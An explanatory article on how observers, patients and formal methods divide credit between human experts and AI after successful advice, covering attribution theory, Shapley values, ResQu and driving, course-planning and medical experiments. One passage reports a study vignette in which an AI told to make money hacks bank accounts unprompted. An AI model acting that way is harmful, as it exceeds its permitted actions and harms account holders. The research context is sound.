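# How people divide credit between human experts and AI after advice succeeds

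## What are people judging when they give credit for good advice?

Doctors, lawyers, financial planners and academic advisors increasingly use AI systems to prepare their recommendations. When a recommendation turns out well, the expert, the client and anyone who hears about it may form a view of who earned the success. Psychologists and computer scientists study these views through experiments, and philosophers debate which of them are justified. People assign credit, meaning responsibility or praise, for good outcomes and blame, meaning responsibility or condemnation, for bad ones. Researchers have paid more attention to blame. Yue and Li (2023), in *The impact of human-AI collaboration types on consumer evaluation and usage intention*, noted that marketing scholars had focused on AI's responsibility for failures and largely overlooked its contribution to successes.

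In an imaginary case, a patient sees a doctor after two months of fever and joint pain. The doctor suspects a common infection, but enters the symptoms and blood results into a diagnostic AI before prescribing anything. The AI ranks an uncommon inflammatory disease first. The doctor rereads the blood results, agrees, and treats the patient for that disease. The diagnosis is right and the patient recovers.

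"Who gets the credit?" sounds like one question about this case. It covers at least five:

1. Who caused the recovery? This is causal responsibility: how far each party's contribution brought the outcome about, apart from any praise.
2. Who deserves praise for it?
3. Who is competent? The answer is attributed expertise, which may or may not match real ability.
4. Whom should the patient trust next time?
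5. Who may overrule whom? A party has corrective authority if others accept its standing to question, overrule or correct someone else's advice.

Suppose the patient's brother hears the story afterwards. He thinks the AI made the difference, since the doctor was about to treat an infection. He praises only the doctor, for bothering to check a first guess, because he thinks a program deserves no more praise than a thermometer. He rates the AI above the doctor on uncommon diseases and below the doctor on everything that requires examining a body. He would send his own children to this doctor, as long as the AI is still available there. He thinks the doctor should be free to overrule the AI, but never the reverse, because the doctor answers to patients and to a licensing board. These opinions don't conflict. The first depends on what would have happened otherwise, the second on what the doctor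 chose to do, and the last on the roles of the doctor and the AI, so a single recovery won't necessarily change them all in the same way.

Philosophers of law have long drawn some of these distinctions. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) takes four senses of "responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: being a cause of an event, having duties or tasks that come with a role, being open to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. In this framework, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it cannot have moral or legal duties, and it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The brother's first two answers fit this framework well. But the paper, which uses a fictitious fatal collision at sea as an illustration, is proposing a way to use the word, and ordinary people may use it differently.

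The evidence on ordinary people is mixed. In cases of harm, they can distinguish cause from blame. *Praise-Many, Blame-Fewer* (Schein, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a child who shoots a sibling with their parents' gun. People see the child as the cause, but hold the parents responsible and blame them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) collected separate judgements of causality, blame and foreseeability for harmful outcomes that involved AI.

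*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found much less separation between these judgments. In the study, 746 people read about a driver with an AI warning assistant who either crashed or avoided a crash. They rated the driver and the AI on responsibility, blame or praise, causal influence, and capacity to have acted differently. When the assistant was active, the AI's ratings on the first three measures rose and the driver's fell. Yet the same participants strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool. They may have meant "responsible" in a purely causal sense, as when a faulty valve is responsible for a leak, but this doesn't easily explain the praise ratings, since people don't usually praise objects like valves.

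### What the doctor, the patient and the onlooker know

The people who might judge the doctor's success have different information. The doctor remembers the first guess, so knows better than anyone whether the AI changed the treatment. But the doctor also has a stake in the answer and may show a self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and explain away failures. The patient sees a confident doctor and then a recovery, and may never learn what the AI suggested. An outside observer has no stake and, in an experiment, is unusually well informed, because a narrator reports exactly what the AI did and that the diagnosis was correct.

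These differences are reason enough not to assume that a result for one kind of judge holds for another. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) compared two kinds in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*. Their 321 participants assigned responsibility for shared human-AI decisions with good and bad outcomes, from the perspective of either the person involved or an observer.

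Philosophers call the patient's position epistemic dependence, which means relying on advice that one lacks the knowledge to check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the standard account, in which the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The patient has not done the medical inquiry, could not do it without years of training, cannot weigh the results and perhaps cannot follow them. Hardwig held that the patient's belief in the diagnosis is still rational, since otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational. But the patient can do little to test the doctor. Confirming a suspicion that a doctor is incompetent would generally require knowing what doctors know, and asking a second doctor only lengthens the chain of people the patient relies on.

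Hardwig concluded that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledge as an expert. A patient might think of a devastating objection to a diagnosis, but only someone with the doctor's training could tell how good the objection was. If that is right, epistemic dependence means that the patient lacks both the doctor's knowledge and the authority to correct the doctor.

Hardwig required that the chain end with someone who has the evidence, and an AI system complicates this. In the imaginary case, the doctor rereads the blood results and sees that they fit, so the chain ends with the doctor. If the doctor had simply accepted the ranking, the consultation would have looked the same to the patient, but the doctor would have been dependent too, with reasons to think the program reliable and perhaps no way to retrace how it reached this answer.

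The patient can see the recovery, but a recovery is weak evidence of competence. Some patients get better untreated, and bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right diagnosis. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied people in roughly this position in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. Their 157 participants asked a simulated academic advisor for a course schedule, and all of them ended up with a valid one. They did not operate the AI themselves, so they had to judge the advisor, the AI and the pair from what they saw in the interaction.

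### How people get from an outcome to a cause

Attribution theory, a part of social psychology, explains how people infer the causes of what they observe. It goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who distinguished causes inside the person, such as ability or character, from causes in the environment. The textbook chapter *Attribution Theory* describes how an observer sees an act, then decides whether the person intended it, and then whether anything coerced them. The observer attributes an intended, uncoerced act to the person's disposition and a coerced one to the environment.

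When a doctor names the right disease, the patient first considers whether the doctor reasoned towards the answer or got it by luck. If the doctor reasoned, the patient then considers whether the doctor was free to disagree with the AI. If the hospital obliges its staff to follow whatever the AI ranks first, the patient learns something about the hospital and its software but very little about the doctor. If the doctor was free to disagree, the patient can infer skill or care. The AI is hard to classify as an internal or external cause. It is external to the doctor, but the doctor decided to consult it and judged that its answer made sense.

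A doctor's reputation depends partly on what people think caused the advice to succeed. According to Macmillan's *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, a textbook chapter, an internal explanation of a good act generally improves the impression of the person, and an external explanation undermines that benefit. The chapter also separates stable causes, which lead people to expect the same behaviour again, from unstable ones. This helps explain why praise and trust can differ. An AI that will still be in the doctor's office next month is both an external and a stable cause, so a patient who credits it may think no better of the doctor but still expect the next diagnosis to be right.

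Harold Kelley, another social psychologist, added two principles for cases with several possible causes. The discounting principle holds that people give a cause less weight the more other causes are present. It applies when each cause alone could have produced the effect. An observer who believes that the AI would have found the disease unaided has less reason to infer that the doctor is skilled, because a mediocre doctor would have had the same success. If the diagnosis had required both the AI's ranking and a physical examination only the doctor could perform, neither would have been enough alone, so the principle would be no reason to give the doctor less credit.

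The augmentation principle works in the opposite direction. The more causes that should have prevented an effect, the more people attribute it to the remaining causes. If the AI had instead ranked the common infection first and the doctor had correctly overridden it, an observer should infer more skill than if there had been no AI, because the doctor succeeded despite the AI's wrong ranking.

Discounting and augmentation are less dependable than they seem. In *When discounting fails*, Rosenfield and Stephan (1977) showed students a video of a man called Bob who became verbally hostile in an encounter group. The study involved no advice, and no success or failure to explain. Before watching, the students read about Bob's personality and the group's attitude to expressing hostility. They then rated how far each had contributed to his behaviour, on a scale from −11 to +11. Strong information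 about one cause changed the ratings of that cause in the expected direction, but had no detectable effect on ratings of the other. For example, when both causes favoured hostility and students had only weak information about Bob's aggressive side, they rated his personality at 7.1 with a mildly permissive group and 7.6 with a strongly permissive one, whereas discounting predicts a drop. In a second experiment, the students read about only one cause. From both experiments, Rosenfield and Stephan concluded that discounting and augmentation may operate only on causes about which the judge has no prior information.

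In experiments about AI, readers may not discount the doctor's skill if the story describes the doctor's training and the AI's accuracy in equal detail. If the story describes only the AI, readers may infer the doctor's skill from whatever part of the success the AI doesn't explain. Real patients often know little about the doctor's training or the AI's accuracy.

### How researchers measure credit

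Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases that participants read and then judge. Vignettes let the experimenter change one detail, such as whether the patient recovers, and hold the rest fixed. But participants have nothing at stake, and they learn facts that a real recipient of advice would not have. Kim and colleagues' course-planning task reduces the second problem by letting participants go through the consultation themselves.

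What participants are judging depends a good deal on how the question after the story is worded. Longin and colleagues used separate agreement sliders for the driver and the AI, from −100 (completely disagree) to +100 (completely agree), so both could score high or both could score low. These sliders don't separate how responsible participants think a party is from how confident they are, since someone can agree completely that the AI was responsible for a small part of the outcome. In their ChatGPT experiment, Yue and Li asked for agreement that the outcome was "the responsibility (contribution) of ChatGPT", which doesn't distinguish causing the outcome from deserving credit for it. They asked the attribution questions only about the AI. In a further experiment, 353 people imagined a hospital check-up and read either that a diagnostic system had helped several patients or that it had been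 involved in a misdiagnosis. This is close to the doctor's case, but the experiment didn't measure the doctor's credit, so participants who gave the system a high score could have given the doctor a higher one.

On other scales, participants divide a fixed quantity between two parties. Yue and Li used a similar seven-point scale to check that readers had understood a story about a smart car, where 1 meant that a person controlled the driving and 7 meant that the AI did. This format may be harmless for measuring control, but it can be badly misleading for credit. Suppose an observer rates each party separately out of 100, giving the doctor 60 and the AI 20 in a routine case, and 70 each in a difficult one. Both get more credit in the difficult case. If the same observer had to split 100 points in the same proportions, the split would be 75 to 25 in the routine case and 50 to 50 in the difficult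 one, so the doctor would seem to lose a third of the credit.

The driving study shows that this worry matters in practice. Longin and colleagues found that when there was no crash, responsibility ratings were 137 points higher for an active AI than for an inactive one, while the driver's ratings were 43 points lower when the AI was active. More than two thirds of the AI's gain therefore had no matching loss for the driver, but a forced split would have recorded all of it as a transfer from driver to AI.

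Schein and colleagues also avoided a fixed total, by giving students a checklist of everyone on two rival basketball teams, coaches included, and letting them tick as many names as they liked. The students held 60 per cent of those listed responsible for a win and 41 per cent for a loss. A checklist shows how widely people spread credit but not how much each person receives, and these teams were entirely human.

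Trust inventories measure how people see the advisor, without considering the outcome. The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, which both studies by Kim's group use, has separate scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence. In the medical study, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 166 people imagined themselves as patients while they watched a technician scan a leg for blood clots. Every scan ended successfully. Participants completed the inventory and rated their general trust in the technician and their willingness to use the technician again. Where an AI took part, they also rated their trust in the AI and in the human-AI team. These ratings separate different kinds of trust, but they don't measure credit, because a patient can trust a doctor for being kind and honest while thinking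 that the software was responsible for the result.

Willingness to return is also only a stated intention. An experimenter can put money at stake instead, for example by letting participants pay for a second opinion from the doctor, the AI or both. People who rate the AI highly on a slider may not want to pay for it. But a paid choice doesn't show why someone made it. Someone who pays for the doctor may think the doctor more skilled, or may just want a person to complain to if the treatment fails.

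## How can one work out who contributed what to a success?

We can only say that a patient gives the AI too much credit, or the doctor too little, if we have an independent figure for what each contributed. Computer scientists, engineers and psychologists have proposed several ways to calculate one. The methods give different results, mostly because they measure different things, and many come from work on accidents and errors.

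### Would it have gone well anyway?

The simplest method is a counterfactual test of whether the outcome would change if one party were removed. Suppose a doctor and an AI consider the same 100 patients, each of whom has one of two diseases. Whenever either of them has the right answer, the pair settles on it.

| Who is right | Cases | Pair succeeds | Doctor alone would succeed | AI alone would succeed |
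|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Only the doctor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 96 | 80 | 90 |

Without the AI there would be 16 fewer successes, and without the doctor 6 fewer. The other 74 would still have happened if either one had been missing, so under this test nobody gets credit for about three quarters of the successes.

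Working out who contributed what to a success is an old problem about causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his own if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, but their definition correctly counts her throw as the cause because it allows one to hold fixed the fact that Billy never threw. That doesn't help when a doctor and an AI both gave the right answer. In those cases, the definition counts the two answers together as the cause and each answer as part of it.

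Another approach gives partial credit for nearly making a difference. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a measure that gives each party 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make its action decisive. When only the AI is right, its answer is already decisive, so N is 0 and the AI scores 1. When both are right, either one's answer would become decisive if the other were wrong, so N is 1 and each scores a half. Over the 100 cases, the doctor gets 6 + 37 = 43 and the AI gets 16 + 37 = 53. Douer and Meyer think the measure has limited value for human-machine systems, because it is deterministic and because people and machines are rarely complete substitutes or complements.

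Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the counterfactual test to whole systems. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, to change one variable and recompute the rest. In their system, the AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a human. They compare this with an imagined system in which the human decides everything. An error is "inevitable" if the human-only system would also have made it, and "avoidable" otherwise. The AI and the designer of the hand-over rule are responsible for avoidable errors. The human is responsible for inevitable errors in cases the AI passed on. If the AI kept the case, the AI and the designer are responsible for the inevitable error, even though asking the human would have changed nothing, because Qi and colleagues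 expect the AI to consider whether to ask.

Researchers tried this on errors in detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 inevitable, and the AI had passed on only 2 of the inevitable ones. A stronger image-recognition model stood in for the human, so no doctor took part.

The paper sorts only bad outcomes. Reversing its comparison gives a matching scheme for good ones, though Qi and colleagues do not propose this. A success is AI-dependent if the human-only system would have failed, and AI-independent if it would also have succeeded. Credit for an AI-dependent success goes to the AI and the designer of the hand-over rule. If the AI handled an AI-independent success alone, it may have saved time but did not change the result. If the AI passed the case on and the human got it right, the human gets the credit, perhaps with some for the designer.

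By this measure, 16 of the pair's 96 successes are AI-dependent. The other 80 include the 6 patients whom only the doctor got right, but this comparison doesn't distinguish them from the rest. A comparison with an AI-only system would identify those 6, but not the AI's 16. A hospital needs the human-only comparison to decide whether to buy the AI, and the AI-only comparison to decide whether it can do without the doctor.

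There is also reason to doubt that praise works the same way as blame. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, blame depends on how much more likely the person's action made the bad outcome than some alternative would have, and it is reduced if the alternative required a large sacrifice. If the same rule applied to good outcomes, Bob would get full praise for Tom's survival because he could have shot him. They therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default, which is what one would ordinarily expect the person to do. They also give more praise when the act required a greater sacrifice, and none for outcomes that the person didn't intend.

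How much a doctor contributes by consulting an AI depends a good deal on the default used for comparison. Consulting raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 per cent. If doctors ordinarily work alone, that is a 16-point improvement. Once the hospital expects everyone to consult, consulting becomes the default and the improvement is zero, although patients benefit just as much.

### Dividing the 96 successes

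The most common way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, credit each with what it adds on joining, and average over every possible order. Two parties can join in only two orders:

- If the doctor joins first, the doctor adds 80 successes and the AI then adds 16.
- If the AI joins first, the AI adds 90 successes and the doctor then adds 6.

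The doctor's value is (80 + 6)/2 = 43 and the AI's is (90 + 16)/2 = 53. These add up to 96, and they match the 1/(N+1) figures because both methods split credit for a shared success equally and give all the credit for an unshared one to whoever was right.

The Shapley value is attractive because it is the only way of dividing credit that meets a short list of fairness conditions. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) lists them: the shares must add up to the total, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, parties that always add the same amount must get the same share, and the credit for two results combined must equal the sum of the credits for each. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the same method to divide a group's blame among its members when they could have prevented a bad outcome by coordinating.

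Qi and colleagues object that Shapley values tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. This is awkward for failures but much less so for successes, where one would expect the larger contributor to get more credit. An older objection, which Friedenberg and Halpern attribute to the philosopher D. E. Cooper, applies to both failures and successes. A stew's flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine, so no ingredient has its own percentage of the taste. If an AI's ranking and a doctor's physical examination produce a diagnosis together but are useless alone, the Shapley value gives each party half the credit. That split comes from the rule that parties in the same position get equal shares, not from a measurement.

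The calculation so far also assumes that with no advice there would be no successes. But with two possible diseases, a coin toss would get about 50 of the 100 right. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe the Shapley value as sharing out the difference between what all the parties achieve and what happens with none of them. With the coin toss as the baseline, only 96 − 50 = 46 successes remain to share. Whoever joins first now adds 50 fewer, and whoever joins second adds the same as before:

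- Doctor: (30 + 6)/2 = 18
- AI: (40 + 16)/2 = 28

Each party's value has fallen by 25, so the gap between them is still 10. But 10 is a bigger part of 46 than of 96, so the doctor's share falls from 45 to 39 per cent. If 70 of the patients had the same disease, someone who always named that disease would get 70 right. The values would then be 8 and 18, and the doctor's share would be 31 per cent, although neither the doctor nor the AI has become better or worse at diagnosis. The right baseline depends on what would happen to a patient who got no advice, which can't be worked out from the formula.

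With a coin toss as the baseline, the totals of 18 and 28 also include penalties for wrong answers, so they are no longer just shares of the successes. When only the AI gets a case right, for example, the doctor's answer is worse than a guess and earns minus a quarter of a success.

Fair shares can also give people bad incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider a creator who can reach the same result by several routes, some of which rely more on other people's work. They prove that if credit adds up to the total and has diminishing returns, it can't depend on the routes the creator didn't take. If, in addition, parties who could never have contributed get nothing, the creator may do best by choosing a route worth a tiny fraction of the best one.

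The 100 cases show a mild form of this. A doctor who works alone has 80 successes and gets all the credit for them. A doctor who consults the AI shares in 96 successes but has a Shapley value of 43. If the hospital based bonuses on these credits, the doctor would earn more by leaving the AI off, and 16 more patients would get the wrong diagnosis. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dividing credit equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route removes this incentive. The doctor then gets 48 for consulting the AI and 40 for working alone, but in the second case the AI also gets 40, even though nobody has switched it on.

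### How much of the decision was the doctor's?

Douer and Meyer's own measure, ResQu, uses information theory to estimate a person's unique share in a long run of decisions. It is the proportion of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once one knows everything the automated system observed, concluded and recommended:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. Y₁ to Yₘ are the system's m measurements, Yₐ is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given". H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of action z and the sum runs over all possible actions. When the system only sorts cases into two classes and the person makes the final choice, the formula becomes

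Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where X is the person's choice, Y is the system's classification and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both together. A score of 0 means that the system's output completely fixes what the person does. A score of 1 means that the person's choices are statistically independent of it.

Suppose the two diseases in the 100 cases are equally common and mistakes fall evenly on both. The final diagnosis differs from the AI's in 6 cases. Uncertainty about the final diagnosis is 1 bit before one knows the AI's answer and about 0.33 bits afterwards. The doctor's ResQu score is therefore 33 per cent, compared with a Shapley share of 45 per cent with the zero baseline.

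A high ResQu score doesn't mean the doctor decided well, because ResQu measures influence over the decision, whether or not the decision is right. If the doctor ignored the AI completely, the two would still agree in 78 cases because both are usually right, and the doctor would score 76 per cent. A doctor who tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. ResQu therefore can't by itself measure credit for success.

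It is more useful for checking whether people know how much influence they have. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two experiments with 60 and 30 students. The students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective while a red or green signal showed an automated system's verdict. Douer and Meyer controlled the accuracy of both the students and the systems. They made the rectangles easier or harder to tell apart, and gave each student 100 trials with each of two systems. For each combination, they calculated the share a perfectly rational inspector would contribute, measured the share students actually contributed, and asked students to rate their own contribution.

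| Student | System | Optimal share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

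The overcautious system almost never missed a defect, but it flagged 65 per cent of the good items. Students sensibly relied on it less.

Less accurate students who had an accurate system departed most clearly from the optimum. They should have left nearly everything to the system, but they took on more than three times the optimal share in both experiments. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests that the students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. In the first experiment, they ended up less accurate than the system was on its own. The equivalent in the 100 cases would be a doctor who rejects 8 of the 16 diagnoses that only the AI gets right. The pair would then succeed 88 times, two fewer than the AI alone.

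Students had a fairly good sense of their own influence. Across the six conditions, their average self-ratings rose and fell with their measured share (r = 0.94). But in a statistical analysis of the ratings, the students' opinion of the system mattered more than their actual share. They also gave each rating after a long mixture of right and wrong answers, so the result isn't specific to successes or failures. And they got feedback on every answer, faster than most doctors do.

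Entropy describes a spread of results over many trials, so nobody can calculate ResQu for one recovered patient. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two substitutes. One compares the person's final beliefs with the beliefs that the system's information alone would support, and with those that the person's own information alone would support:

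Resp(xₐ) = D(xₐ, xₐS) / [D(xₐ, xₐS) + D(xₐ, xₐH)]

Here xₐ is the set of probabilities that the person finally gives to the possible states, xₐS is the set based only on the system's information, xₐH is the set based only on the person's own information, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a doctor would put the chance of the inflammatory disease at 20 per cent from their own reading of the blood results, 80 per cent from the AI's information alone, and 70 per cent from both together. The final estimate is closer to the one based on the AI's information, so the doctor's share is below a half.

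The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew. The action with the highest expected benefit scores 1, and worse actions score less. Douer and Meyer were thinking mainly of accidents, but neither formula includes the outcome, so both also apply to successes. A doctor who makes the best-supported choice gets the same score whether the patient recovers or dies.

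### Effort, ability and force

People don't necessarily judge joint work by any of these standards. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) compare several models of how people judge it in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*. They use an invented game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength, the most force they can produce, and an effort, the fraction of that strength they use. Each contestant's force is strength times effort, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

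Suppose Ann and Ben are lifting a box that weighs 6. Ann has a strength of 10 and uses 40 per cent of it, so she produces a force of 4. Ben has a strength of 4 and uses 75 per cent of it, so he produces a force of 3. Their combined force of 7 lifts the box. If credit is proportional to force, Ann gets slightly more than Ben, and if it is proportional to strength, she gets far more. If it is proportional to effort, meaning the percentage of their strength each person uses, Ben gets nearly twice as much as Ann.

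The counterfactual models in the study also use the chance that the lift would have failed if a contestant had tried less hard, treating every lower level of effort as equally likely. That chance is 75 per cent for Ann and 67 per cent for Ben. A contestant's credit rises with their own chance of causing failure and falls with their partner's. Averaging these two considerations gives Ann 0.54 and Ben 0.46. The model that best fits people's judgements averages these figures with actual effort, which gives Ann 0.47 and Ben 0.60, so Ben gets more credit although Ann did more of the lifting.

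This combined model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the credit people gave for successes and at 0.92 with the blame they gave for failures. When people instead handed out bonuses, effort alone predicted the amounts almost perfectly (0.97 for successes). Three OpenAI language models from 2024, since surpassed by newer ones, gave answers that mostly tracked force.

The contestants were human, so applying this to an AI is an extrapolation. An AI that ranks diseases in a second has plenty of something like force, but its effort is hard to define. If people judge a doctor working with an AI in the same way, they may give a struggling doctor more credit than the doctor's 43 of the 96 successes would suggest. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since effort shows how willing a partner is to contribute, which is worth knowing before working with them again.

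### Choosing the tool, checking it and answering for the result

Every calculation above depends on which parties it includes and what it assumes each could do alone, and small changes to either can affect the results more than the choice of formula does. The figure of 53 for the AI assumes that the AI could act without a doctor. If the hospital never allows that, the AI alone produces no successes, and the Shapley values become 88 for the doctor and 8 for the AI, even though the diagnoses are the same. The original calculation also leaves out the manager who bought this AI instead of a worse one. If we add the manager as a third party and assume there would be no AI without them, the doctor gets 55 and the AI and the manager get about 20 each.

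Credit for checking is just as hard to assign. The doctor and the AI disagree in 22 cases, and by assumption they settle on the right answer every time. In 16 of those cases, the doctor has to recognise that the AI's diagnosis is better and give up their own. The original Shapley calculation gives the doctor no credit for this, because the AI would have been right anyway. But a doctor who couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones would get many of those 16 cases wrong, or some of the 6 in which only the doctor was right.

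Outside such tidy examples, people also shape the task before anyone solves it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced contributions through 638 real records of people working with AI. The AI contributed 11 to 26 per cent of the shaping of goals, but substantially more of the concrete, lower-level requirements. When people in a separate user study saw this kind of analysis of their own work, their estimates of their contribution changed by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The records do not show whether the work succeeded, but the findings suggest that the good self-knowledge of Douer and Meyer's students may not carry over to open-ended work, where nobody marks each answer right or wrong.

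Even a perfect record of contributions wouldn't settle who is accountable for the result. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) compares two peer reviewers. One forms a view of the paper and uses AI to polish the wording. The other submits AI-written objections that they can't defend. Ye adds that an AI's objection may be acceptable if the reviewer has independently assessed it and agrees with it. A record of where the objection came from can't show whether the reviewer has taken responsibility for it. Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgements that someone must be able to explain, endorse and correct.

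By some of these measures, the doctor may have contributed little to the 96 successes. Whether the doctor therefore deserves less praise is a separate question. But if a patient returns with a new symptom and asks why the doctor ruled out an infection, the doctor is the one who has to explain.

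## When AI advice works, how do observers divide the credit?

The driving study by Longin and colleagues offers an early result on how outsiders credit an AI for a success. On a 200-point scale, participants rated a working AI assistant 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash. Their ratings of the driver differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. People seem to give an AI far more credit than blame, and a human about as much of one as the other, though the details of the experiment leave room for a simpler explanation.

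Each participant read one short story in which Alex drives a new car through fog towards a stop sign while another car, which has priority, approaches the junction. Alex's car has an AI assistant that scans the surroundings with radar and warns of danger. Longin and colleagues varied whether the assistant was working or had an electrical fault, whether it spoke or vibrated the steering wheel, and whether Alex crashed. Participants then rated how much they agreed with separate statements about Alex and the AI. Longin and colleagues combined the ratings for speech and vibration because they were similar.

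This table shows how many points more responsible participants thought the driver was than the AI:

| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| AI not working | 143 | 165 |
| AI working | 68 | −14 |

After a crash, observers held a working AI partly responsible, but much less so than the driver. After an escape, they held the two about equally responsible. The AI's rating was 14 points higher than the driver's, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

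Longin and colleagues ran the crash stories first, with 388 people, and the avoided crash later, with another 358, rather than assigning people to an outcome at random. The 86-point difference is therefore between two groups that might have differed from the start. The groups were similar in age, education and familiarity with AI, although 12 per cent of recruits failed the quality checks in the first stage and 19 per cent in the second. A general difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the result. If the second group had been more inclined to agree with statements, its ratings of the broken assistant should have risen too, and they didn't.

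The wording of the statements is a bigger worry. After a crash, participants considered whether the AI was "responsible for the accident". After an escape, they considered whether it was responsible for avoiding an accident. Someone who agreed with the second statement might have meant that the AI prevented a crash, or that preventing crashes is the AI's job. Agreeing in the latter sense gives the AI no credit. Other statements were clearer, for example that the AI deserved praise for preventing an accident. Participants also praised the AI more for the escape than they blamed it for the crash, so the ambiguity is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

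### Did the AI earn the extra credit?

*The Social Role of AI Advisers* (Longin, 2023) gives the full text of the stories. Whenever the assistant is working, it warns Alex of the danger ahead, and Alex follows the advice and brakes. The stories are identical until the outcome, where one continues "As a consequence, Alex avoids a crash" and the other "Nevertheless, Alex crashes".

The AI gives a correct warning in both stories. In one, the warning leads Alex to brake, which prevents a crash. In the other, braking isn't enough, but nothing the AI did made the crash more likely. A reader who credits the AI for the escape and doesn't blame it for the crash has understood the story correctly. Similarly, if an AI correctly diagnosed two patients, and one recovered while the other died despite the right treatment, few people would hold the AI as responsible for the death as for the recovery.

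This asymmetry can arise without bias. Suppose an AI's advice raises a patient's chance of recovery from 60 to 80 per cent and never harms anyone. Of 100 patients who get the advice, 80 recover, and 20 of those would not have recovered without it. The advice made the difference in a quarter of the recoveries and in none of the failures, so an observer who knew this and judged each case correctly would still give it more credit than blame.

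Participants gave the AI some of the blame for the crash. They rated a working assistant 47 points above a broken one. Some may have assumed that the warning came too late, since the story doesn't give its timing. Others may have noticed that the assistant is supposed to tell the driver which way to swerve, but Alex brakes.

The driver's ratings are harder to explain by contribution. Like the assistant, Alex did the same sensible thing in both stories, and braking no more caused the crash than the warning did. If participants had considered only what each party contributed, they should have given Alex much more credit than blame too. The most likely reason for the difference is that drivers have duties that assistants lack. A driver who hits a car with priority at a stop sign is usually at fault even if they braked, perhaps because they were going too fast for the fog. The contrast between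 86 points and 3 may therefore reflect the blame that comes with being the driver as much as any special generosity towards AI.

To test whether the AI label mattered, Longin and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 194 people read about a car with fog lights instead of AI. Whether the fog lights worked made no significant difference to the ratings of either the driver or the lights. But fog lights only help a driver to see. They don't warn of anything or recommend an action, so a simple radar alarm would have been a closer match for the AI. Every story also ended in a crash, so the follow-up can't show how much credit fog lights would get if the driver avoided one. It might be a lot, since people readily say that a seat belt saved someone's life.

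When an AI causes harm, people blame it heavily. In an experiment by Carro and Lagnado, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to make money, and the AI hacks into bank accounts without being told to. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. For causing the harm, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42. So the modest blame in the driving stories probably doesn't reflect a general reluctance to blame machines.

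### When the advice leads to good and bad results alike

A fairer comparison of credit and blame would use an AI that contributes equally to good and bad results. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) comes close. In its experiment, real people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offsetting charity. The points were worth money. Before choosing, some of them read advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option, written by another participant or by OpenAI's GPT-4.

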